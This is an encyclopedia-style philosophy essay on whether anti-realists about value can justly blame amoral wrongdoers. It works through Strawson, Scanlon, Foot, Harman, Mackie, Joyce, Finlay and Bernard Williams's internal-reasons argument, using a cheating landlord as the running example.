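# Can Anti-Realists About Value Blame Wrongdoers, and Can Agents Be Blamed for Aims That Others Gave Them?

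## Blame, reasons and value without objective facts

Blame is the response people make to someone who has acted badly, or shown a bad attitude, when they hold that person responsible for it. Philosophers have mostly discussed two questions about blame separately. The first concerns people who think that things are good, bad or reasons for action only because somebody cares about them. Can they justly blame a wrongdoer who does not care about morality and who, on their view, may have had no reason to behave better? The second concerns agents who got their aims from somebody else, for example through hypnosis, indoctrination or, in recent debates about artificial intelligence, a company's training methods. How much is such an agent to blame, and how much is whoever supplied the aims?

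### Resentment and changed relationships

Much of the modern discussion goes back to P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture that tried to reconcile two camps in the dispute over free will. One camp justified blame and punishment by their good effects on behaviour. The other held that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true, that is, roughly, if earlier causes fix everything people do. Strawson thought that good effects were the wrong sort of basis for blame, and that blame did not require determinism to be false. He looked instead at how people feel when they deal with one another. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help me or acting out of contempt, but I resent him in the full sense only if he acted out of contempt. People resent the ill will or indifference that an injury shows. Philosophers call this attitude the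 agent's quality of will.

Strawson called resentment a reactive attitude. Its counterparts are indignation, which we feel on behalf of other people, and guilt, which we direct at ourselves. All three rest on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of goodwill.

Some pleas, such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed", show that the injury involved no ill will. The demand stays in place, and the agent remains an ordinary responsible person. Someone who makes a plea such as "he's only a child" is instead asking us to stop making the demand of the agent at all. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the agent as someone to manage, treat or train, whom we can fight but not quarrel with. Strawson included people "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense" in this group, which raises a problem discussed below.

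T. M. Scanlon's 2008 book *Moral Dimensions* bases blame on relationships rather than on emotions, as Strawson had. According to Mason (2011), *Blame*, Scanlon holds that to judge a person blameworthy is to judge that his action shows an attitude towards others that damages the relations they can have with him. To blame him is to make that judgement and change one's dealings with him accordingly. Scanlon's example is a friend, Joe, who makes cruel jokes about him at a party. Scanlon may stop confiding in Joe, but he need not feel resentment and might just feel sad. The account covers strangers through what Scanlon calls the moral relationship, which holds between all rational beings. A wrongdoer can lose other people's trust, their readiness to make agreements with him, and their pleasure when things go well for him, but he keeps his claim to be rescued in an emergency and to have promises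 to him kept.

In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of the book, Gibbard called this part revolutionary. It ties blame to what an action means, which does not depend only on whether the action was permissible. Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but his reasons are rotten.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) reports two objections to Scanlon's account. R. Jay Wallace complains that it "leaves the blame out of blame", and Susan Wolf gives the example of a hot-headed, loving family whose members blame each other all the time without damaging their relationships. Mason adds that sadness is the wrong kind of feeling, because it responds to an unhappy outcome and not to a person who has violated a legitimate demand. These objections count against Scanlon's claim to have found what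 blame essentially is, which he has since dropped. In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), he sees no point in arguing about what blame really is, though he still thinks that philosophers have paid too little attention to changed relationships. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, propose that blame has a thinner core, an aversive attitude towards someone that rests on the belief that he is blameworthy. This attitude normally leads to resentment, rebukes and demands.

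### Blameworthy, or merely useful to blame

In *Subjectivism and Blame*, Sobel (2009) explains what "blameworthy" means by comparing it with "funny". A joke told at a funeral can be funny even though laughing would be wrong, because only some of the considerations that bear on whether to be amused, all things considered, bear on whether the joke is funny. In the same way, a person can be a fitting target of blame even when blaming him is not the thing to do. Brink and Nelkin's two ordinary examples are blame that would be counterproductive and blame that would be hypocritical because the critic has done the same thing.

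Conversely, blaming someone may improve his behaviour even if he is not blameworthy. Mason compares this to the way a falsehood does not become credible because it would be nice to believe it. *Praise and Blame*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the objection that if usefulness were all there was to it, a wrongdoer would deserve criticism only in the sense that a cracked mug does, because it helps if everyone knows about the crack. So the fact that blame deters an uncaring wrongdoer, or people like him, does not show that he is blameworthy.

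### Anti-realism about value, and subjectivism about reasons

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the contrast with a diamond. That it consists of carbon does not depend on us. That it is worth $1,000 does, since if we all thought it worth less, it would be worth less. Anti-realists think that moral value is more like the price than the carbon, or that there are no moral facts of either kind. The main versions are these:

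- Moral subjectivism: a moral judgement reports the speaker's own attitude. "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", and it is true if the speaker does disapprove.
- Relativism: a moral claim is true or false only relative to some person or group. This is anti-realism only if attitudes or customs settle the relative truths; someone who thinks that the universe itself assigns different duties to different castes is a relativist and a realist.
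- Expressivism: a moral judgement expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact. In A. J. Ayer's early version, from 1936, "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.
- Constructivism: there are moral truths, and they hold because of what people value or would agree to under suitable conditions. Nobody discovers them lying about independently of that.
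- Error theory: moral judgements purport to state facts, there are no such facts, and so the judgements are untrue. The error theorist stands to morality as the atheist stands to religion.

Subjectivism about reasons has a confusingly similar name and a different subject. It is a claim about what an agent has reason to do. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, whether or not it moves the agent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), two people are deciding where to have dinner, and one restaurant's onion rings, the size of doughnuts, count in its favour. A subjectivist about reasons holds that they count in its favour for Max only because going there would serve some desire or concern of his. Most subjectivists look to the concerns he would have if he were fully informed, so that ignorance alone cannot rob him of a reason.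 (Bernard Williams's "internal reasons", which an agent could reach by sound deliberation from the motivations he already has, are a close relative.)

Anti-realism about morality does not entail this view, though people often hold the two together. If value comes from valuing, it seems natural to look for a person's reasons in what that person values, but anti-realism leaves open whose attitudes matter. An expressivist can say that a cruel man has reason to stop, whatever he wants, and thereby express her own attitude to cruelty. A realist can hold that cruelty is objectively wrong and that some people have no reason to care. So an anti-realist who rejects subjectivism about reasons escapes the puzzle that follows, at least in its usual form.

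### The landlord

Suppose a landlord cheats his tenants. He keeps their deposits for made-up reasons, bills them for repairs that nobody made, and picks tenants too poor to hire a lawyer. He is neither confused nor compulsive, and he knows how losing the money harms them. Even if he had every relevant fact and a month to think it over, he still would not mind. He has no hidden sympathy that the details could bring out, no wish to be honest, and no fear of getting caught, since he has arranged things well.

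Most people would call him blameworthy. The tenants resent him, the neighbours are indignant when they hear, and he can hardly plead that he didn't know or that somebody pushed him. Yet that verdict, which the third claim below puts in general terms, clashes with the first two, and many philosophers find both of those attractive:

1. A person is blameworthy for an act only if he had sufficient reason not to do it.
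2. What a person has reason to do depends on his own concerns, as they would be if he were fully informed.
3. Some people are blameworthy for acts that their own concerns, even when fully informed, give them no sufficient reason to avoid.

Suppose that the landlord is blameworthy. Then, by the principle that blame implies reasons, he had sufficient reason not to cheat. If subjectivism about reasons is true, that reason must come from a concern he has now or would have with fuller information. The story rules out both. So he had no sufficient reason not to cheat and is not blameworthy, which contradicts the supposition. Any two of the claims can be true together, but not all three. Philosophers call the general problem the amoralism objection to subjectivism, where an amoralist is a rational agent with no moral concerns. *Revisionist Responses to the Amoralism Objection* (2016) uses this name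 in its title.

Strandberg (2021), in *Moral blame and rational criticism*, reports that philosophers who write about blameworthiness generally presume that blame implies reasons. He illustrates this with Anna, who neglects to help a friend in financial trouble. If the friend turns out to be a millionaire, Anna had no reason to help and is not blameworthy for refusing. But refusing a rich friend is presumably not wrong either, and that would explain the absence of blame just as well. The principle has a weak version, on which the wrongdoer needs only some reason against the act, and a strong version, on which the balance of all his reasons must be against it.

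An older puzzle raises the same problem about wrongness instead of blame. If an act is wrong only when the agent has a reason not to do it, and reasons depend on desires, then whether it was wrong of Hitler to order genocide depends on what Hitler wanted. One reply is that an act can be wrong even if the agent has no reason to avoid it. This reply doesn't by itself solve the problem about blame, because someone can grant that the landlord acts wrongly and has no reason to stop, yet still doubt that it is fair to blame him.

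### Ways out

One response is to concede that the landlord is not a fitting target of resentment, though he acts wrongly and the tenants should sue him and warn others. Strawson's remark about people without moral sense lends this some support. But the landlord plans, bargains, and may well resent anyone who cheats him, so he seems very unlike the people Strawson had in mind when he wrote of treatment and control. How serious this concession is depends partly on how many people are like the landlord. Sobel notes that someone who ties reasons to motivation can consistently hold that all or almost all human beings have most reason to behave morally. Such a person would need grounds for thinking people so alike, such as a common evolutionary history.

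Another response is to deny that blame implies reasons. The landlord treats his tenants' interests as nothing, whether or not he has a reason to treat them otherwise. If resentment responds to quality of will, that may be enough to justify it. Scanlon's definition of blameworthiness also contains no condition about the agent's reasons, and the tenants have grounds to stop trusting the landlord either way. But Strawson's attitudes rest on a demand, and there is something odd about demanding that a person do what he has no reason to do. Whether this makes the demand unfair is one of the main points in dispute.

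A philosopher can also reject subjectivism about reasons and say that the tenants' hardship counts against cheating them, whatever the landlord cares about. This is the obvious view for realists to take. Anti-realists may take it too, but they must then explain how the landlord can have a reason that comes from neither his own attitudes nor any objective fact. Expressivists answer that saying he has this reason expresses the speaker's attitude. To some people, this will seem to blame the landlord by the speaker's standards while treating those standards as the landlord's own.

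The most ambitious response keeps the link between reasons and motivation and tries to show that every rational agent has moral reasons, so that the landlord could not be both fully rational and as unmoved as the story describes. Christine Korsgaard, in the Kantian tradition, argues from the principles that anyone must act on to be a rational agent. Michael Smith expects that all agents would end up wanting the same things if they had full information and time to resolve the conflicts among their desires. Richard Joyce objects that the desires people end up with depend on the ones they started with. The burden seems to lie with Smith, since nothing in the idea of consistent, well-informed desire obviously rules the landlord out. Sobel also mentions Mark Schroeder, who bases reasons on desires and argues that reasons are easy to come by because desires are. Perhaps, then, even the landlord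 has some reason to be honest, which would satisfy the weak version of the blame principle. The strong version also requires the reason to be weighty, and Schroeder does deny that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it.

Even if Korsgaard's and Smith's arguments work, they awkwardly imply that the landlord's vice is a failure of rationality. Strandberg tests this link between vice and irrationality with Beatrix, a computer technician who diverts taxpayers' money into a secret account after studying the system, weighing her options and making sure that nobody will ever find out. She is greedy, but people would more naturally call her clever than stupid. A defender can reply that a person may be clever about means and still irrational in her ends, but this stretches the ordinary meaning of "irrational".

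### Where the landlord's values came from

Suppose now that the landlord was once an ordinary, decent young man, and that a business partner who wanted a ruthless manager secretly used hypnosis, or something stronger, to make him care about nothing but the rent. Suppose too that he would not mind if he learned of it. According to subjectivism about reasons, this history does not change his reasons, because they depend on the concerns he has and not on how he got them. Many people will nevertheless want to move some or all of the blame to the partner. P. F. Strawson listed "His mind has been systematically perverted" among the pleas that make us suspend resentment, though he did not say how much perversion is needed, or how it differs from a bad upbringing. Galen Strawson holds that people are truly responsible for how they are mentally only if they brought it about that they are that way.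 Scanlon replies that what makes blame appropriate, at the most basic level, is generally something about a person's mind that was never under his control. If Scanlon is right, the landlord's lack of control over his character is not enough to excuse him, because ordinary people did not choose their characters either.

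## 1972 to 1977: wrongdoers who may have no reason to be moral

Between 1972 and 1977, three philosophers took seriously the idea that people like the landlord have no reason to behave better. Philippa Foot thought we could still convict them of villainy. Gilbert Harman thought we could call them evil, but not say that they ought to have acted otherwise. J. L. Mackie thought that moral claims, as people ordinarily mean them, are false, no matter whom they are about.

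### The rules of etiquette

Kant distinguished two sorts of statement about what people ought to do. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because of what he wants or what is in his interest, while a categorical imperative applies to him whatever he wants. Even philosophers who accepted little else in Kant agreed that moral judgements were categorical. Foot argued against this view in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972).

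She granted that we use "should" in two ways. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, thinking that he is on his way home, we take it back when we learn that he is going somewhere else. But we don't take back "you should not cheat your tenants" when we learn that the landlord doesn't care about them. Rules of etiquette work the same way. One should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if one thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take this back on learning that the man is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Yet the man may have no reason to comply. So a "should" can apply to someone regardless of what he wants and still give him no reason to comply, and anyone who thinks that the moral "should" is different needs an argument.

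Foot could find no argument that worked. She thought the landlord could hate to be a victim of fraud himself without being inconsistent, because she saw nothing inconsistent in wanting other people not to do to you what you propose to do to them. Nor need he be irrational, because irrational people defeat their own purposes, and the landlord is furthering his. Such a man, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She suspected that the feeling that morality is inescapable came from strict teaching. People can feel as if they are falling when they are not moving downwards, and they can likewise feel that they "have to" keep a promise without detecting any special kind of necessity.

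Kant would answer that the landlord ought to care about his tenants. Foot accepted this as a correct use of the moral "ought", but denied that the fact that he ought to care gives him, in itself, any reason to start. She thought that people who disagree are trying to give the word "a magic force". In her view, decent people care about others, though not because they ought to, and this gives them reasons to be charitable and honest. She hoped they would come to think of themselves as volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice. She pointed out that the citizens of Leningrad held out through the siege without worrying that only their shared devotion to the city stood between them and the Germans.

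Since "villainy" is a word of condemnation, Foot presumably thought that such wrongdoers could still be blamed. If so, she has to give up the principle that people can be blamed only for what they had reason not to do. But her comparison of morality with etiquette raises another problem. "I don't care about etiquette" is a fairly good answer to someone who complains about a badly worded reply, and Foot has to explain why "I don't care about morality" is such a bad answer to the tenants. She can say that the tenants lose money they need, and that contempt for people is worse than contempt for etiquette. This seems right, but it means that the blame gets its force from the landlord's ill will and the harm he does, and that saying he "ought" to have acted differently adds very little.

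### Gangsters and visitors from space

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman tied the moral "ought" itself to the agent's motives. He thought that morality arises from implicit agreements, in which each person intends to treat the others in certain ways provided that they do the same. Some moral judgements make sense only in relation to such an agreement, much as a dog is large only in comparison with other dogs, or with animals generally. Harman called these "inner judgements", and they include judgements that someone ought not to have done something or that it was wrong of him to do it. Anyone who makes an inner judgement implies that the agent had a reason to act differently, and endorses that reason.

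Harman treated this "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(A, D, C, M)

A is an agent, D a type of action, C the considerations that bear on it, including the agent's circumstances, and M a set of motivating attitudes that the speaker assumes the agent and the audience share. Roughly, the formula means that, given attitudes M and considerations C, the best reasons favour A's doing D. Suppose that a colleague has promised to come to a meeting. C includes her promise, and M is the intention, which she and her colleagues share, to keep promises to one another. If her father falls ill, C changes, and perhaps she ought to go to the hospital instead. If she never had the intention in M, she lacks the attitude on which the reasons depend.

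Harman's examples are people, or other beings, who lack the relevant attitudes. Visitors from space land on Earth without the slightest concern for human life. He says we would call them dreadful enemies and fight them, but it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us. A contented employee of Murder, Incorporated grew up respecting the "family" and despising everybody else. His next assignment is to kill a bank manager, and moral arguments would merely amuse him. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him, but Harman thinks it a misuse of language to say that it would be wrong of him to kill the man. We can also say that Hitler was evil, that what he did was wrong, and that it ought never to have happened. But Harman thinks it sounds odd to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews. It sounds too weak, because it treats him as somebody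 whom our moral considerations could have motivated.

Saying that Hitler ought not to have had the Jews murdered may sound weak only because the crime was so enormous. Harman replied with the case of Stalin, who, on a sympathetic view, dreaded the deaths he was going to cause but went ahead because he thought the alternative even worse. It sounds less odd to say that this man ought not to have done it, although he too killed millions. The comparison gives Harman some support, but if a child asks whether it was wrong of Hitler to have the Jews murdered, the natural answer is "yes", which suggests that the judgement is true and merely too obvious to be worth making. Parents also don't find out whether a small boy minds hurting his sister before they tell him that he ought not to have hit her.

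Harman kept the link between demands and reasons. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, he holds that a set of moral demands applies to a person only if that person has strong reasons to adhere to it. If the landlord has no such reasons, our demands don't apply to him.

On Scanlon's account, it seems that we can blame someone whom we call evil even if we won't say that he ought to have acted otherwise. The bank manager's widow sees the killer as an enemy because of his attitude to her husband, and that changes her relations with him about as much as anything could. Strawson's account makes this more doubtful, because resentment rests on a demand that we usually make by saying "you ought not to have done that." Someone who drops that demand and thinks only about how to catch the killer is close to taking what Strawson called the objective attitude.

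Still, we don't call tigers or floods evil. We use the word for someone who understands what he is doing to people and does it anyway, and a widow who uses it is probably indignant. So what Harman allows can be blame, in the sense of a hostile response to ill will. What he rules out is reproach, because to reproach the killer is to tell him that he should have acted otherwise. As a result, a killer with some conscience is open to a complaint that a colder killer escapes. Harman could say that the colder killer gets a harsher judgement instead. But the widow may want to say that the killer owed it to her husband not to kill him, and being told that he is evil, or an enemy, doesn't give her that. (Whether his upbringing among gangsters should lessen the blame is a separate question, about values that other people have given us.)

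### Reasons that hold whatever one wants

Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) begins, "There are no objective values." A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* explained that Mackie was rejecting a view about the status of moral values, not the practice of morality. He accepted evaluations that are relative to a standard. Once people have agreed on standards for grading apples, the quality of a particular apple is a matter of fact. Whether the landlord violates a given moral code is also a matter of fact.

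But Mackie thought that people who call cheating wrong mean more than this. He thought they also mean, as part of the ordinary meaning of moral words, that the landlord has to stop, whatever he or anyone else wants. The main ground for thinking so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if wrongness did not bring reasons with it, the landlord could acceptably say, "Yes, I know it's wrong, but I have no reason to avoid what's wrong".

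Mackie then argued that there are no such reasons, because they would be rules of conduct that were somehow part of the universe, and nothing we know about nature suggests that it contains any. Richard Joyce later relied less on the strangeness of the idea and more on a theory of reasons. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2001 book *The Myth of Morality* defends a form of subjectivism about reasons. If he is right, moral talk is systematically mistaken, just as outsiders think Polynesian talk of *tapu* is.

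This is the error theory that most, but not all, philosophers find in Mackie. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he believed in moral values, but only subjective ones, which depend on people's desires, goals and choices. On that reading, people could be blameworthy in a similarly subjective way.

On the usual reading, if nothing is wrong, then it seems that nobody is blameworthy, assuming a blameworthy person is someone who has done wrong without an excuse. This conclusion doesn't depend on how cold the landlord is. It also covers a man who steals from a friend and hates himself for it, even though he had plenty of reason, by his own lights, not to steal. Harman's doubts are about people outside our moral agreements, whereas Mackie's argument applies to everyone.

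An error theorist could try to rescue blame by separating it from wrongness. The landlord's contempt for his tenants is a psychological fact, which no error theorist needs to deny. But "blameworthy" means that blame is a fitting response, and "fitting" is another evaluative word. Blameworthiness might survive if "fitting" works like "funny" in Sobel's comparison, since hardly anyone thinks that a good joke gives people with no sense of humour a reason to laugh. But if calling the landlord blameworthy means that he deserves to suffer, whatever anyone wants, Mackie's argument applies in full. In *Retributivism*, Mackie later used the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment as a test case for whether moral principles are objective, a question that he thought nobody could settle by analysing moral language.

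### Does ordinary morality make this mistake?

Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, agrees with Mackie and Joyce that no reasons bind people regardless of what they care about, but he denies that ordinary moral talk assumes otherwise. He thinks that when we call an act wrong, we mean roughly that it violates certain standards or frustrates certain ends. We leave these unmentioned because our listeners usually share them, just as a rugby captain in a huddle needn't add "if you want to win". When we condemn the cult leader Charles Manson, we judge him by our standards without asking about his. Finlay's view is close to Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette, which he notes she later retracted. He adds that morality seems much weightier than manners because we care far more about what it protects.

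Finlay compares morality with motion to show that people can be wrong about what morality is and still make true moral judgements. An ancient mariner sees two ships, one at anchor and one adrift, and says that only the second has moved. If asked, he would say that motion is absolute, which is false. But his remark about the ships is true, because he has noticed that one of them moved relative to its surroundings. The word "witch" works differently. People apply it only to women who they think have supernatural powers, and nobody has such powers, so every claim that someone is a witch has been false. Finlay thinks that "wrong" works like "moved". His evidence is that we can still call the serial killer Fred West's crimes wrong while imagining that he had no reason at all to refrain from them.

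Joyce's last line of defence is an argument from blame:

1. We hold wrongdoers blameworthy whatever their own ends and standards are.
2. To hold someone blameworthy is to judge that he failed to respond to reasons that had authority for him.
3. So moral practice commits us to reasons that have authority for people whatever their ends and standards.

The second premise is a version of the principle that blame implies reasons. Joyce is also a subjectivist about reasons, so he resolves the conflict over the landlord by concluding that ordinary people are mistaken when they blame the landlord.

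Finlay replies that we don't generally blame people for ignoring their reasons. A man who never saves for his old age may be ignoring excellent reasons, but we don't resent him for it. We blame people when they act against things that matter to us, and Finlay suggests that this may be enough for blame, provided that the act comes from a bad character. The landlord shows such a character because he knows what he is doing to his tenants and is unmoved. Someone who acts in ignorance doesn't show a bad character, and neither does an animal. So we can explain the usual excuses without assuming anything about the wrongdoer's reasons. Philosophers went on to argue about whether blame involves anything more, and the question remains open.

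Finlay also points out that an act could be wrong even if nobody was ever blameworthy for anything. He admits some sympathy with this position, because the more he knows about people's circumstances and psychology, the readier he is to excuse them. So his defence of moral judgement is only a half-hearted defence of blame. He remarks that we can call an apple bad without thinking that this gives the apple a reason for anything, and that perhaps Manson "is just a bad apple". The comparison works well enough for wrongness, but we don't resent apples, so he also needs the point about character to defend blame.

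Joyce answered with a story about a judge at Nuremberg, which Finlay discusses in his rejoinder, *Errors upon Errors* (2010). The judge prefaces his condemnation of the Nazis with "According to our standards". Joyce objects that this says too little, and that people would want the judge to drop the phrase. He also complains that Finlay's view makes the condemnation about our own feelings and desires, when it should be about what the Nazis did.

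Finlay agrees that the judge says too little. He thinks this is because people who leave their standards unmentioned talk as if everybody shared them, which puts pressure on others to share them. A judge who mentions the standards removes that pressure. But if the relevant end is human wellbeing in general, the condemnation is about human wellbeing rather than about us. The judge is saying that the Nazis acted against it, which is true whatever he or the Nazis cared about.

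This answers the complaint about direction, but it does less to explain what the judge is doing when he makes a demand of a defendant who doesn't care about human wellbeing and has no reason to. According to Finlay, the judge is using a rhetorical device, and a Nazi who understood this could reply that he felt the pressure but was not persuaded by it. Finlay concedes that people at such a trial may well want morality to have more force than it really has, but he denies that this wish is essential to moral talk. It is hard to decide between him and Joyce, because philosophers have no agreed way of telling which assumptions belong to the meaning of a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Lewis, who thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, that there are values loosely speaking, and that the choice between these ways of speaking is "mainly a matter of temperament".

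Jaquet (2025) reports in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* that Joyce now also argues that moral facts require moral responsibility, and that there is no such responsibility. On this argument, the landlord's case is no more puzzling than anyone else's. Jaquet rejects both premises. He thinks that some moral facts don't require responsibility, much as Finlay separated wrongness from blame, and that some form of responsibility exists.

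### Blame after error theory

If error theorists are right, they have to decide what to do about the practice of blaming. This is part of what *Ethics Without Errors*, a thesis on error theory, calls the "Now What?" problem.

Abolitionists would more or less give up moral language, except in plays, jokes and the like. An abolitionist tenant could still hate her landlord, sue him and warn the neighbours, but she would stop thinking that he deserved to suffer. Some people will see that as a gain, because the belief that people deserve to suffer has encouraged a great deal of cruelty. But the idea of desert also protects the innocent. If nobody deserves punishment, "he didn't do it" is no longer a complaint about injustice, and an innocent man can only hope that others want to spare the innocent or find it useful to do so.

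Joyce prefers to keep morality as a useful fiction. According to *Morality*, a review of his 2024 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most people who call themselves error theorists also want to preserve morality's role in people's lives. A fictionalist would go on calling the landlord blameworthy without believing it, as people say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. This may work for guilt, since someone can use a story to help himself resist temptation. It seems less suitable for punishment, because the offender really is imprisoned. If the landlord is to blame only in a story, the fictionalist needs some other justification for punishing him, such as deterrence. Finlay objects that if moral talk is still worth having once we stop believing in absolute authority, it is hard to maintain that its whole point was to refer to such authority.

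A third option is to replace the faulty concept with a better one. "Blameworthy" could come to mean that someone has violated standards we endorse because he did not care about what they protect. Finlay thinks the word already means something like this, so he and such a reformer would disagree about the word's history but hardly at all about how to treat the landlord.

Foot and Harman were not error theorists, but they too wanted to change how we judge wrongdoers. *Revisionist Responses to the Amoralism Objection* groups them with Bernard Williams for this reason, and argues that critics miss the point when they object that such views let amoral people off. Some subjectivists had already rejected the ordinary verdicts, often on social and political grounds. They had therefore not overlooked the problem, but they still have to persuade the tenants that the new way of judging is an improvement.

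## 1979 to 1995: Bernard Williams on reasons and blame

Foot and Harman both relied on the idea that some people have no reason to behave well. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher who distrusted systematic theories of ethics, gave the most influential defence of that idea in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1995) applied it to blame. Williams accepted that blaming someone implies they had a reason to act differently, and that a person's reasons depend on their own concerns. He therefore had to accept that something is wrong with blaming a man like the landlord, at least in the way we usually do.

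### Petrol and gin

A man wants a gin and tonic. The bottle in front of him contains petrol, but he thinks it is gin. Williams thought it more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and only thinks he has. His belief would still explain why he drank it, and given that belief he would be acting rationally. A man may also have a reason without knowing it, such as a reason to open the cupboard when he wants gin and doesn't know that there is some inside.

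So reasons depend on what someone would be moved to do if he got his facts right and thought properly. Williams called the starting point of this thinking the agent's motivational set. It contains desires in the ordinary sense, but also loyalties, long-term projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things, and none of these has to be selfish. His condition is then:

A has a reason to do X only if a sound deliberative route leads from A's motivational set to doing X.

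The condition concerns having any reason at all, even one weaker than the reasons on the other side. Williams understood deliberation to include much more than finding means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one. Someone with two conflicting aims may find a way to pursue them one after the other, or may have to decide which matters more. Deliberation also involves imagination. Picturing the winters on a remote island may end one man's longing to live there and give another man the desire to do so.

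Williams admitted that this makes it vague what reasons people have, since no sharp line separates rational thought from inspiration or conversion. He thought a theory of practical reasoning ought to preserve this vagueness. But the vagueness also makes it hard to be sure that anyone is as cut off from moral reasons as the landlord. Williams made a similar point about a man who needs medicine and denies any interest in his health. If we tell him that he has a reason to take it, we probably think that at some level he must want to be well, and we seldom know that this is false. We are simply told in the landlord's story that he would never come to care, but we could rarely know this about a real landlord.

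The condition corrects people's factual mistakes but not their moral ones. Williams's reason, quoted in Skorupski's *Internal Reasons and the Scope of Blame* (2009), is that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting facts and reasoning right. The man at the bar wants gin, so he wants to know what is in the bottle. Nothing similar guarantees that he wants to be decent. Kant thought that correct deliberation would lead anyone to morality, whatever they started out wanting. If Kant was right, moral reasons are internal reasons that everybody has. Williams did not rule this out by definition, but he thought that Kant's argument failed.

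### Owen Wingrave joins the army

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family want him to become a soldier, as all his male ancestors did. Owen hates everything about military life. We can imagine his family saying that there is a reason for him to join the army, and refusing to take it back even when they learn that nothing he cares about could lead him to do so. They would then be claiming that he has what Williams called an external reason, one that doesn't depend on his motivations. Williams argued against such reasons roughly as follows:

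1. If something is a reason for a person to act, then he must be able to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only what motivates a person can explain his intentional actions. An external reason is supposed to exist whether or not anything motivates him, so its existence alone explains nothing.
3. Owen's *believing* that family honour was a reason to enlist could explain his enlisting. But if he believed this, he would have the motivation, and so he would have an internal reason.
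4. A defender of external reasons must therefore show how Owen could acquire the belief by thinking about the matter correctly, and not just because his family made a moving speech. This thinking could not start from his present motivations, since if it did he would have had an internal reason all along.

Williams saw no way to meet the last condition. He concluded that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else, such as that it would be better if Owen joined up. Williams called it "bluff" to imply that Owen is irrational while admitting that nothing he cares about supports enlisting.

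The example helps Williams's case because most readers sympathise with Owen and think family honour is a poor reason to go to war. If we replace Owen with the landlord, and the regiment with the tenants' rent money, the claim that the landlord is ignoring a reason sounds much less like bluff.

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, reports that many critics, including Christine Korsgaard and Russ Shafer-Landau, think the argument begs the question. If there are external reasons, a fully rational person responds to them, and the landlord's indifference may itself be irrational. The fourth step assumes that rational thought has to start from a person's existing motivations, which the critics deny. John McDowell suggested that a person might come to see his reasons through something more like conversion than reasoning.

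Finlay thinks this objection misses what Williams meant. On his reading, Williams held that to believe something is a reason is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. The argument then begs no question, but it works only if this analysis is right, which Skorupski doubts. He imagines supporting the death penalty as a deterrent, until someone persuades him that punishment should leave the criminal a chance to return to society with a clean slate. He would conclude, without consulting his desires, that there had been a reason to oppose the death penalty all along. Perhaps "reason" is a basic idea that we can't define in other terms. If so, Williams has not shown that external reasons are impossible, though we can still fairly ask what the Wingraves are telling Owen beyond what they want him to do.

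### The man who neglects his wife

Williams's main example in the 1995 essay is a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams called such a man a hard case if no sound deliberation would lead him to care. We may think that we can blame him anyway. But if blame requires reasons, blaming him requires external reasons, and if there are no external reasons, something is suspect about blame.

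In *Why Blame?*, Gardner quotes this argument and gives two answers. The first is that there are external reasons, which he assumes without argument. The second is that some blame doesn't need them. We say "you only have yourself to blame" to someone who wanted to catch the last train home but missed it. This shows that blame as such isn't tied to external reasons, but Williams could agree. The traveller had an internal reason to leave earlier, whereas the husband has no internal reason to be kinder. People also don't resent the traveller.

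Williams linked blame for a particular act, which he called focused blame, to advice. When we advise the husband to be kinder, we try to find something that matters to him. We may point out that his wife will leave and that he will hate living alone. When it is too late for advice, we blame him by saying that he ought to have been kinder. Williams thought this implies that *he* had a reason to be kinder, and not only that *we* had a reason to want him to be. If he is a hard case, he had no such reason, and we could not have appealed to one in advising him either.

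We can still criticise the husband in many other ways. In the 1979 paper, Williams mentions calling someone inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, or saying that he, and things generally, would be much nicer if he had different motives. The wife can say all this to her husband's face. Like Harman, Williams thought that one complaint was unavailable, but he added that people who insist on it seem to want to convict the man of irrationality, which is not the main thing wrong with him.

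T. M. Scanlon replied in an appendix to his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. He pointed out that to call a husband cruel or inconsiderate is to accuse him of a deficiency, since he isn't moved by things that should move him. But if his wife's unhappiness gives him no reason to act differently, why is it a deficiency not to be moved by it? This question threatens the criticisms that Williams wanted to keep. Williams could answer that people can fall short of a standard they have no reason to meet, as a bad dancer may have no reason to dance better. But we call someone a bad husband or a bad human being in a tone that we don't use about dancing. Williams would have to explain this difference by how much we care about cruelty, and Scanlon would say that we care because there are reasons to.

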